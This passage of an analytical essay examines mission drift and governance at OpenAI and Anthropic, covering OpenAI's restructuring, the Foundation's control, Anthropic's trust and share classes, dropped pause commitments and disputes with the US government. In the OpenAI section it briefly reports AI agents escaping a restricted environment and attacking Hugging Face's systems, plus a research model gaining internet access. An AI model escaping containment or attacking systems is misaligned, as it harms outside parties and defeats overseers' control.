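| 2024 | Ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity | None | Removed |

Press accounts disagree about how long the word "safely" was in OpenAI's mission statement. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that it was in every filing before the 2024 one, but the mission texts quoted in the same article show that it first appeared in 2022. The confusion is understandable because every version from 2016 to 2023 mentioned "safe AI technology". OpenAI did remove safety from the mission statement in the 2024 filing, but "safely" had been there for only two years.

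The 2024 date of that return is also misleading. Altman signed it on 17 November 2025, almost three weeks after the company's restructuring, so the new wording accompanied the restructuring instead of preceding it. The 2018 Charter had already defined the mission in nearly the same words. Elsewhere in the return, OpenAI still wrote of building AI that "safely benefits humanity" and described a new safety committee.

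The deleted phrase about financial return is more revealing. OpenAI kept it in its tax returns through 2023, although its subsidiary had been raising money from investors since 2019. An outsider who read only the mission statement would have missed this change in how OpenAI paid for its work. In the 2022 return, OpenAI also said that its related companies must pursue the mission "unencumbered by profit incentives". The 2023 return, which Altman signed in November 2024, repeats OpenAI's claim that the companies are legally bound to the mission but omits those words. By the time he signed it, investors had agreed to put in billions of dollars on the condition that the profit caps be removed.

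The wording of a mission statement matters to anyone trying to hold directors to account. Willison notes that the tax authorities can use the statement to judge whether a charity still deserves its exemption. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies hybrid organizations, wrote that the boards would be hard to hold accountable for safety if their mission did not mention it. His worry is reasonable, but in the same period two states obtained safety commitments that are easier to enforce than a mission statement in a tax return.

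### The restructuring of 2025

In late 2024, investors put $6.6 billion into OpenAI. According to Gioino, the money would become debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company without profit caps. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* had proposed using convertible debt to discourage drift, but OpenAI's investors used it to make the founders' structure expensive to keep.

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that would run the business. The charity would have received shares and a budget for charitable work but lost control of the business. Former employees and charities objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware were already investigating. In May 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control.

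OpenAI completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Rob Bonta described a year-and-a-half investigation and said he had won concessions to protect the charitable assets and prioritize safety.

The charity kept control of OpenAI in 2025 because California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had the authority to defend that control and OpenAI needed his cooperation. A lawsuit by California or Delaware could have delayed the restructuring for years while investors waited. Bonta didn't depend on OpenAI's staff, so they couldn't defeat him by threatening to resign. An attorney general has less influence once such a deal is complete. He can still sue over a broken commitment, but he must prove the breach,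 and the company no longer needs his agreement to get its money.

OpenAI removed the profit caps. The chair of its board emphasized in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the Foundation would have a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. That is true, but the Foundation gave up most of its claim on the largest possible profits. Suppose the caps had limited all investors and employees to a combined $500 billion, paid before the Foundation received anything. The amounts below ignore later share issues and the Foundation's right to extra shares.

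| Company's total payout | Charity's part under the caps | Charity's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $400 billion | $0 | $104 billion |
| $676 billion | $176 billion | $176 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

With these numbers, the Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is moderately successful and worse if AI makes its owners extraordinarily rich. The caps existed mainly for the second case. OpenAI can argue that it would never have reached that point without the investors' money, and this may be right. But a lab could justify nearly any concession to investors this way, and the argument isn't based on new evidence that unlimited returns are good for humanity. Removing the caps is therefore harder to defend as a legitimate revision than creating the company in 2019.

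### Why Musk's lawsuit failed

Musk sued OpenAI in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew the case, and filed another in federal court that August. He argued that Altman and others had used his charitable donations to build a business for private gain. In May 2026 he lost because he had filed too late. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose.

Time limits of this kind usually start when the person suing knew, or should have known, about the alleged wrong. OpenAI announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, more than five years before the federal lawsuit. Time limits are useful because memories fade and an organization can't plan if every old decision remains open to challenge, but they work badly against mission drift, which often happens in small steps. A donor who sued in 2019 would have faced a company with capped profits under a charity's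 control, and a judge might well have found no harm. By the time the harm seemed clear to Musk, the early steps were too old to sue over.

California gives its attorney general ten years to bring a case over the misuse of charitable assets, far longer than a private plaintiff normally gets. The state had declined to join Musk's lawsuit and negotiated its own agreement instead. Musk was also poorly placed to defend the charity, because he had founded a rival AI company, xAI, in 2023. In early 2025, he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the charity's controlling interest, but the board refused the offer.

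The lawsuit was still somewhat useful because it revealed details of Altman's investments in companies that do business with OpenAI, which other critics have since used. But private lawsuits can also burden organizations that aren't party to them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed non-profit critics in litigation over its restructuring, so a small charity that comments on a large lab's mission may have to pay lawyers to search its email.

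### Who controls OpenAI now

The Foundation's power comes from a special class of stock, Class N, which carries the right to appoint the company's directors, rather than from its 26% stake. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every member of the company's board and can replace them at any time. At the restructuring, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. Together these holdings make up 74% of the equity, which Gioino described as 74% of the Foundation's control being given up, although equity does not determine who appoints the board.

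The Class N stock would let the Foundation keep control even if it sold all its ordinary shares, as Bracy and Aguilar (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. Novo Nordisk's foundation, by contrast, would lose its votes if it sold its shares. Bracy and Aguilar, who belong to a coalition of OpenAI's critics, present OpenAI's arrangement as a risk that investors should know about. But it helps the mission, because the Foundation could sell its shares, invest the money elsewhere, and then halt a product without hurting its own finances.

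For now, if a delayed model cut the company's value by $10 billion, the Foundation's stake would fall by $2.6 billion. The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares, which pays out only if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI says this aligns the Foundation's resources with the company's growth, but that is a doubtful benefit for an owner that may need to slow the company down.

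Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board. If the Foundation considered replacing the company's board, those nine would be voting on their own positions, and the other two would need at least four of them to win a majority. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid fragmented governance. This argument has some merit, because directors who know the company well are harder to mislead, and the 2023 board suffered from poor information. But two or three people who sat only on the Foundation's board could have provided independence without much fragmentation. OpenAI initially agreed to just one, with a second to follow within a year.

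The strongest safeguard on paper is the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety for the whole organization. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, attends the company's board meetings without a vote. According to Delaware's attorney general, the 2025 terms let the committee stop the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is a stricter duty than directors of a public benefit corporation ordinarily have.

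The reach of that duty depends on what counts as a safety question, and Bracy and Aguilar note that the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions". Suppose managers want to release a model three weeks early to match a rival. They might call this a commercial decision about timing, which would let the directors weigh profit, while the committee might call it a safety decision because it would shorten testing, which would bar them from doing so. The Foundation has a good claim to settle the dispute because it has sole authority over safety decisions, but nine of its directors would also have heard the commercial case as members of the company's board.

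OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with California gives the attorney general grounds to act if the Foundation neglects these duties. According to Bracy and Aguilar, his office has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI.

In June 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially to list its shares, so regulators could review a draft before the public saw it. A listing would not let new shareholders elect the board, but it would make it easier for employees to sell their shares. The daily share price would also reflect investors' views of the directors' decisions. A public company has to disclose its main risks and conflicts of interest, which would give the attorney general and other outsiders information they now get mainly from lawsuits and leaks.

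### The Foundation's assets and grants

The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million and ended it as the largest American charity by assets, with about $167 billion, according to a New York Times report on its latest tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total is made up of $140.2 billion in company shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. Almost all of it therefore depends on a single company, and about a sixth depends on that company's future growth.

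The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025. Most of this went to 208 American non-profits for work such as youth technology training, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). These are worthwhile causes, but few have much to do with whether advanced AI is safe.

The grants were about 0.02% of the Foundation's year-end assets. A private foundation of the same size would have to spend roughly $8 billion a year under the 5% rule. The OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, so neither that rule nor the fines on private foundations that control a business apply to it. The comparison is also a little unfair for 2025, because the Foundation acquired its stake in late October and could not easily turn it into cash.

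The OpenAI Foundation's giving has since grown quickly. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reported in December that the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars. Its priorities now include disease research and reducing the harms of AI. Even a tenth of that $1 billion would be a large sum for the small field of safety research outside the labs. But the recipients would come to depend on money from the owner of a company they might need to criticize.

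### The campaigners' report card

A year after the restructuring, campaigners published the *OpenAI Report Card*, which graded OpenAI against its agreement with California. They concluded that the company had met the minimum requirements for non-profit control but had not honored their intent. They also accused it of dismantling its safety teams and of self-dealing.

The campaigners' count of the directors is correct. OpenAI listed eight Foundation directors in its description of the structure and added three in 2026. Of these three, the finance executives David Vélez and Robin Vince sit on both boards, while Paul Christiano sits only on the Foundation's. OpenAI appointed Christiano on 9 September, about seven weeks before the deadline, though the campaigners complain that it did so at the last minute.

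The campaigners are partly wrong when they write in their summary that OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring. OpenAI broke up two of the four, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, in 2024, before the restructuring, and the campaigners' own details spread the closures over roughly two years. Their source for the full list, including the 2026 closure of a team called Preparedness, is a careers blog. Closing a team also doesn't prove that the work stopped, because a company may move its researchers to other groups.

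The end of OpenAI's Superalignment team was more serious than a reorganization because the company had made the team a measurable promise. In July 2023, OpenAI said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team, which was to work for four years on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The journalist Jeremy Kahn reported that month that the team had never received the promised share. Neither the board nor anyone outside OpenAI had a practical way to make the company keep its promise.

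The campaigners have substantial evidence of conflicts of interest. About two months after the agreement with California, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chip company in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes. Altman also has a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that has discussed selling electricity to OpenAI. Whether any of this was self-dealing depends on who approved the contracts and whether the terms were fair. Even if every contract was fair, directors responsible for protecting a charity's mission should not repeatedly have to prove that their dealings are fair.

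The campaigners also blame OpenAI for a serious accident. In July 2026, the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a restricted environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general is investigating. The accident would be evidence of mission drift if OpenAI had cut its precautions to save time or money, and the investigators are best placed to find out whether it did. The accident alone doesn't show drift, since a lab with excellent intentions could also lose control of a model.

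### What OpenAI has done since the accident

Christiano helped develop the technique of training AI models on human feedback, led safety research at OpenAI until 2021, and later worked on AI safety for the US government. His seat on the Foundation's board makes it harder for managers to dismiss a safety concern as uninformed. But he has only one of that board's 11 votes, and he is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

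OpenAI also paused some of its most valuable work. It reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

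The pause delayed OpenAI in a close race, so it is better evidence of commitment than a new slogan. But it lasted only 11 days, and OpenAI was under investigation and preparing to sell shares at the time. A company that cared only about its legal position might have done the same. The pause would be stronger evidence about the safeguards if the Safety and Security Committee had ordered it over the managers' objections.

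OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are written arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Under this process, a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. For example, the case for letting staff use a model might rest on the claim that it can't leave its test environment. Reviewers could look for the evidence behind that claim and ask what would happen if it were false.

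This makes it easier to see where a decision went wrong, but the conflict of interest remains if the people who write and approve the safety case also gain from the release. The committee could reduce the problem by hiring outside experts to challenge each case and publishing their main objections. It has the authority to block a release if the answers are poor, and unlike the directors of 2023, it could do so without dismissing anyone.

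## Anthropic: a trust that elects most of the board

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation rather than a charity, so investors could expect profits from the start. Willison (2026) found that its earliest charter stated its purpose as developing AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit, which is just as broad.

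The public can't enforce a public benefit corporation's purpose, so Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects four of the company's seven directors and has no financial stake in the company. The LTBT is a purpose trust, which means it serves a purpose instead of named beneficiaries. Anthropic wanted its directors to have the right accountability and incentives for decisions with effects far beyond the company.

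Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 20 November 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner 2026) reports that the company sold nearly $120 billion of shares, including a private sale to suppliers, and that only about $2 billion of the proceeds went to existing shareholders. Almost all of the money therefore funds the company's work, unlike in the Compartamos sale, where the proceeds went to existing owners and the bank received nothing. The listing also brought new voting rules.

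### Five classes of stock

The table is based on the cover page of Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the document that American companies file before selling shares to the public. The "general vote" elects the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose and decides shareholder proposals.

| Class | Holder | Voting power | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
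| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly strategic partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The LTBT | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |

The founders' 50.1% doesn't shrink when Anthropic issues more stock or when they give away their own shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts their holdings at about 240 million Class A shares each, which together make up roughly a tenth of the company. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their shares.

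At the closing price on 20 November, each founder's shares were worth about $21 billion. If delaying a model cut the share price by 10%, each founder would lose $2.1 billion on paper, about $1.7 billion of which they had already promised to others. The founders therefore have less to gain from rushing a release than most owners with stakes of that size. The trustees have nothing to gain from rushing, which is the main reason to let them elect most of the board.

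After the listing, Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google held 13.4%, both in shares without general voting rights. The shares become voting shares if sold to an unaffiliated buyer, so other investors can gain those votes later.

### What the trustees can and can't do

The trust has five seats. According to Zinner, the trustees fill vacancies by majority vote, after notifying the nominating committee of Anthropic's board. They serve one-year terms, with no limit on renewals. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), by the lawyers who designed the trust, describes its original rules. Under those rules, Anthropic chose the first trustees, and later trustees had to consult its directors and chief executive about new appointments.

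The trust is a self-perpetuating board with some influence from management. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such committees but exempts companies that a single holder controls, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. Annual terms let the trustees quickly drop a lazy colleague, but also let three trustees drop one who keeps objecting.

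Anthropic describes the trust as a check on how it develops and deploys AI. However, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. If they thought a model was too dangerous to release, they could advise the board not to release it. If the board refused, they could replace their four directors, and the new directors could vote against the release or dismiss the chief executive. This takes several steps, and the trustees would have to learn about the danger in time.

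Morley and colleagues say the trust has a broad right to request information, but Anthropic can refuse requests that would expose confidential customer data or clearly cost too much. The trust also receives advance notice of certain major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), reports that these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else under the charter in force before the listing.

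The 2023 agreement allows Anthropic, and stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough, to enforce the trust's terms in court. But they are the parties least likely to complain that the trustees had let Anthropic become too commercial. State attorneys general could defend OpenAI's mission because they protect charitable assets, but Anthropic has no charitable parent for them to protect.

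### If the founders disagree or leave

The seven members of the founders' company are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of them can decide how to cast the Class F vote (Wise 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member.

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share follows the public vote. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a shareholder proposal. If 60% of Class A votes favor it, 60% of the Class F votes also count in favor, and the proposal passes. A deadlock among the founders would therefore give investors the deciding vote on general matters and on three board seats, but not on the trust's four.

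The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have been at the company for 90 days in a row. If each founder independently had a 5% chance of leaving in any year, the chance of this happening would be about 51% within 20 years and 83% within 30. The rules that apply after the founders leave matter at least as much as the current ones to whether Anthropic will keep its mission for decades.

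At that point, the board will divide into three groups of similar size with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report on the filing. A hostile buyer would then need several annual elections to replace all the directors chosen by the general vote, and the trust's directors would still hold a majority. The Class T share does not expire. Even if someone not bound by Anthropic's mission acquired it, directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on public benefit.

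The trust would then be mainly responsible for protecting the mission, but its membership changes quickly. Only one of the five original trustees, the chair Neil "Buddy" Shah, was still serving when Anthropic filed to go public three years later. If all the trustees were replaced every four years, and each new group gave the founding purpose 90% of the weight the previous group did, about 48% of the original weight would remain after seven replacements, or 28 years.

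### The designers' case and the critics' reply

Morley and colleagues, who were Anthropic's outside lawyers, argue that the trust combines commitment with flexibility. The founders believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales, so they needed investors. The lawyers therefore included a "failsafe" that let a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority would rise as the technology became more powerful. The failsafe protected investors from eccentric trustees and allowed Anthropic to correct mistakes in what the lawyers call "a kind of modest experiment".

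The website AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' safety practices, replied in a 2024 post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether the trust had any power. Its main complaint was that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust by a majority that Anthropic had not disclosed. If a few big investors could reach that majority, they could overrule the trustees or abolish the trust whenever the trustees acted against them.

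The same critic then obtained the charter from the state of Delaware and published the thresholds in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The critic considered the thresholds that applied until November 2025 fairly low, and couldn't judge the later ones without knowing who held the shares. In a later comment on that post, the critic tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". The critic also passed on an unverified view that the stockholders' right to enforce the trust was normal in Delaware and mattered only if trustees broke the rules. The trust agreement itself was still unpublished when loops wrote in October 2026.

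### Who can weaken the trust?

The table's first two columns give the thresholds in the 2024 charter, which did not count non-voting shares or the trust's own shares. The last column combines an account of who can overrule the trust, from *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), with a general rule of Delaware law.

| | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
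| Simple route | 75% of voting power | 85% of voting power | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| Alternative route | Majorities of the founders' shares, the first investors' shares and other voting preferred shares | 75% of the founders' shares, 50% of the first investors' and 75% of other voting preferred shares | |
| Directors who must also agree to a charter change | 75% | 75% | At least a majority |

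The board's role made the older rules stronger than the 85% threshold alone. On a board of five, 75% meant four directors, so once the trust had elected three, at least two of them would have had to support reducing its powers. The critic also found a clause that seemed to stop Anthropic from disempowering the trust while the Class T stock existed, which was hard to reconcile with the charter's other provisions on this point.

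The September 2026 charter was clearer, according to loops, who found no way in it for shareholders to override the trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. Any outside power to dissolve the trust therefore had to come from the unpublished trust agreement. Fortune (2026) had reported in June on a paper that argued Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust.

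Mowshowitz claims that, since the listing, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. They would have to do this by changing the trust's powers rather than in an ordinary election, because the founders' share elects only three directors and only the trust can remove the other four.

Changing the charter would be difficult. Delaware law requires the board to propose an amendment before stockholders vote on it, and the trust elects most of the board, so the trustees could block an amendment there unless they had lost control of the directors they elected. A class of stock also generally gets a separate vote on an amendment that would take away its special rights, and the trust could use that vote to block the change because it holds the only Class T share.

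The trust agreement offers a more plausible route. In 2023 it let stockholders change the trust without the trustees, and Anthropic could have given this power to the Class F and Class E shares. Popular AI describes Class E shares as carrying a vote on specified protections, and protecting the trust is an obvious use for shares that have no financial value and no general vote. Mowshowitz's reading is therefore plausible, but "overrule" suggests a quick veto of one decision, whereas the founders and employees would more likely rewrite the trust's rules or end it.

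If he is right, the power to end the trust has moved from investors to insiders. This would better protect the mission from investors. Had the old 85% threshold applied to the new general vote, the founders would have needed about 70% of the Class A votes to reach it, and nobody could have reached it without them. But the trust also exists to check management, and founders run the company. During OpenAI's 2023 crisis, most employees sided with the chief executive against the board. In a similar dispute at Anthropic, employees who sided with the chief executive might be able to vote to end the trust that had opposed him.

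The employees could also protect the trust, since the founders would need their agreement and many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission. But it is hard to know how they would vote if their shares were worth millions and the trustees were holding back a profitable model.

### How the trust has used its powers

The trust has been slow to fill seats on the board and among its own trustees. It should have elected its first director in 2023, but Anthropic didn't announce the choice, Jay Kreps, until May 2024. By then two trustees had left and had not been replaced. One of them, Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

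The trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board in November 2024 but did not do so until April 2026. It then appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, which gave it four of the seven directors. Kreps resigned in May, leaving three directors on each side, and his seat was still vacant on 7 October. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had the deciding vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The trust's directors therefore seem to have held a majority for only about a month before October.

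A vacancy can thus weaken the trust without anyone voting to weaken it. Zinner also notes that filling one of the trust's four seats requires an extra approval. If the approver refuses, the trust could be left with three of the seven seats, even though the charter gives it four. A simple remedy would be to let the trust's remaining directors cast the missing vote until the trust fills the seat.

None of the four trustees made a career in AI safety. Shah runs a global health organization, Richard Fontaine is a national security expert, Ben Bernanke is a former Federal Reserve chairman and Christopher Stubbs is a physicist. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in January, was no longer a trustee in October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, which seems fair given these backgrounds.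 The trustees would need independent technical advice before overruling managers who say a model is safe.

### The bills Anthropic has to pay

Non-voting shares limit suppliers' influence over elections, but suppliers can still affect Anthropic through their contracts. Five of the seven companies in the private sale provide it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. Zinner found that suppliers' contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. There is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to influence Anthropic's conduct.

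Anthropic has promised to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of that is due in the year starting October 2026. Mowshowitz gives revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year. At that rate, a year's revenue wouldn't quite cover the $70.7 billion, and the full commitment would take more than 13 years of revenue.

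The roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from the share sale could pay for a short delay. A long one would be much harder because the company has ordered capacity on the assumption that it will keep growing. The trustees could refuse a launch without losing money themselves, but the company would still have to pay its bills. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* described this pressure from "superstakeholders", which persists even when suppliers have no votes.

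*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the political scientist Sarah Kreps, who expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors look at whether the authority to pause a release still holds after a missed revenue target. Anthropic has not yet faced that test as a listed company, but it made several expensive or controversial decisions in 2026.

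### The end of the unilateral pause commitments

In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous. If the safeguards fell behind, Anthropic would pause training until they caught up. The policy was one of the most specific promises any AI company had made, and outsiders treated it as evidence that Anthropic differed from its rivals.

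In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the unilateral commitment. The new policy relied on public safety goals and regular risk reports, and it separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic said its reasons were that tests for dangerous capabilities often gave ambiguous results and that governments had done little to regulate AI. It also argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Kaplan told TIME that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone. According to the magazine, Anthropic still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

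The argument that this was a legitimate revision starts from the founders' own reasons. They always intended to stay at the frontier because they thought a lab that fell behind would lose its influence over safety. They also hoped other companies would copy the policy and governments would turn it into law. By 2026, rivals had not accepted equally binding limits and the US Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. A pause by one company would then delay dangerous AI only until a competitor built it. On this view, dropping the promise was more honest than keeping one the company no longer believed it should honor.

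On the opposing view, competition was hardly new evidence, because in 2023 the founders already had rivals and had left one of them to start Anthropic. A promise to pause is useful mainly when a company has strong reasons not to pause, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that moment was getting closer. A 2024 revision of the old policy already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection, and Anthropic could have relied on that exception if the case arose. Instead it gave up a promise that outsiders could check and kept one that depends on its leaders' opinion of the race.

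The evidence supports making the promise conditional, but not letting Anthropic judge for itself whether the condition has been met. The company could have promised to pause whenever the other leading labs agreed to do the same, and named an outside body to decide when they had. That would have answered the objection about less careful rivals and kept a standard that others could enforce. Ending the duty to stop alone was a legitimate revision, but removing the outside check is closer to drift.

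The trust's directors did not yet have a majority in February 2026, so the decision is weak evidence of how a board under the trust's control would behave.

### Disputes with the US government

In early 2026, Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep unsafe suppliers out of defense work. In August, a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a new hearing (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026). The ruling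 still stood in mid-November.

Holding to those limits under such pressure is good evidence that the company's leaders will accept losses for some of their principles. It may also have helped attract staff and customers who share those principles, so the net cost is hard to estimate. The executives made the decision, and there is no sign that the trust had to force them, so the episode did not test the trust.

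*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This reasoning is a problem for any safety lab, because a lab needs that ability to stop customers from misusing its models. If governments buy AI only from companies that give up this ability, a lab may have to choose between its safeguards and its largest potential customer.

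On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department also used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats this as part of a de facto licensing system, although the president's June order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

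The 19-day withdrawal fell short of expropriation, because the state took no assets and returned control of the models, but it came closer than anything investors had done. Neither the Class F share nor the trust could have prevented it, because both only determine who governs the company. The withdrawal also gave a rough idea of what a short pause costs. Revenue in the following quarter was 45% higher than in the previous one, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing and blamed mainly on the quality of the models. Anthropic evidently survived 19 days without its best products, though it could still sell the older ones. A six-month pause, with competitors releasing new models throughout, would be harder to survive.

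### METR's review and Amodei's call to slow down

The new scaling policy relies on risk reports, so their quality matters more than it did under the old one. In October, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

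Anthropic deserves some credit for giving METR information that led to published criticism. Some examples Anthropic withheld from the public version made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. But the models' limited capability is only a temporary protection, since Anthropic is trying to make them more capable. The review would be more useful if Anthropic had said beforehand which finding would make it delay the next model. Without such a rule, Anthropic can continue as planned even if METR publishes a worrying report.

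Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development in September. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. Under these laws, the government could block risky training, and a lab might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself.

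Sacks's suspicion is understandable, because large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones. But the proposed waiting period would burden the leading labs most, including Anthropic. The plan also fits the reason Anthropic gave in February, that it could not slow down alone. According to Mowshowitz, the company told investors it would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies did not, but the other measures had to apply across the industry.

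He also reads the filing as putting AI that improves AI at the core of Anthropic's business plan and warning that the company would lose to its rivals without it. Its chief executive is therefore asking lawmakers to slow the process that its investors are funding. Someone could do both without hypocrisy if they believed that the race is dangerous and that leaving it would not help. But Anthropic's calls for regulation are weak evidence of restraint until it accepts a disadvantage that its competitors do not.

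### The statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, two days before the listing was complete, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organizers also cited the February decision on pauses. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, along with people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

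If Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's business plan correctly, the company's own documents support the complaint about racing. METR's review also gives some support to the broader charge, since METR found that low capability was keeping the risk down more than the company's safeguards were. The number of signatures adds little support, because people who want AI to develop faster and people who want it to stop can both dislike Anthropic without agreeing on what a safe company would do.

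The statement is a judgment about safety, and a company can be unsafe without having drifted from its mission. Anthropic's founders planned from the beginning to build and sell frontier models, on the theory that careful people should be among the leaders. If that theory is wrong, the company could follow its founding purpose and still make the world more dangerous. Of the two charges, only the one about the pause commitments concerns a promise that Anthropic made and then withdrew.

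## Google DeepMind: safety promises inside a parent company

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve other problems. Google bought the company in January 2014 for about $600 million. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) notes that the sale gave DeepMind a cash-rich parent, which OpenAI and Anthropic still lack. The founders also wanted promises about safety, which they had to get from Google as DeepMind's future owner.

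### The terms of the sale

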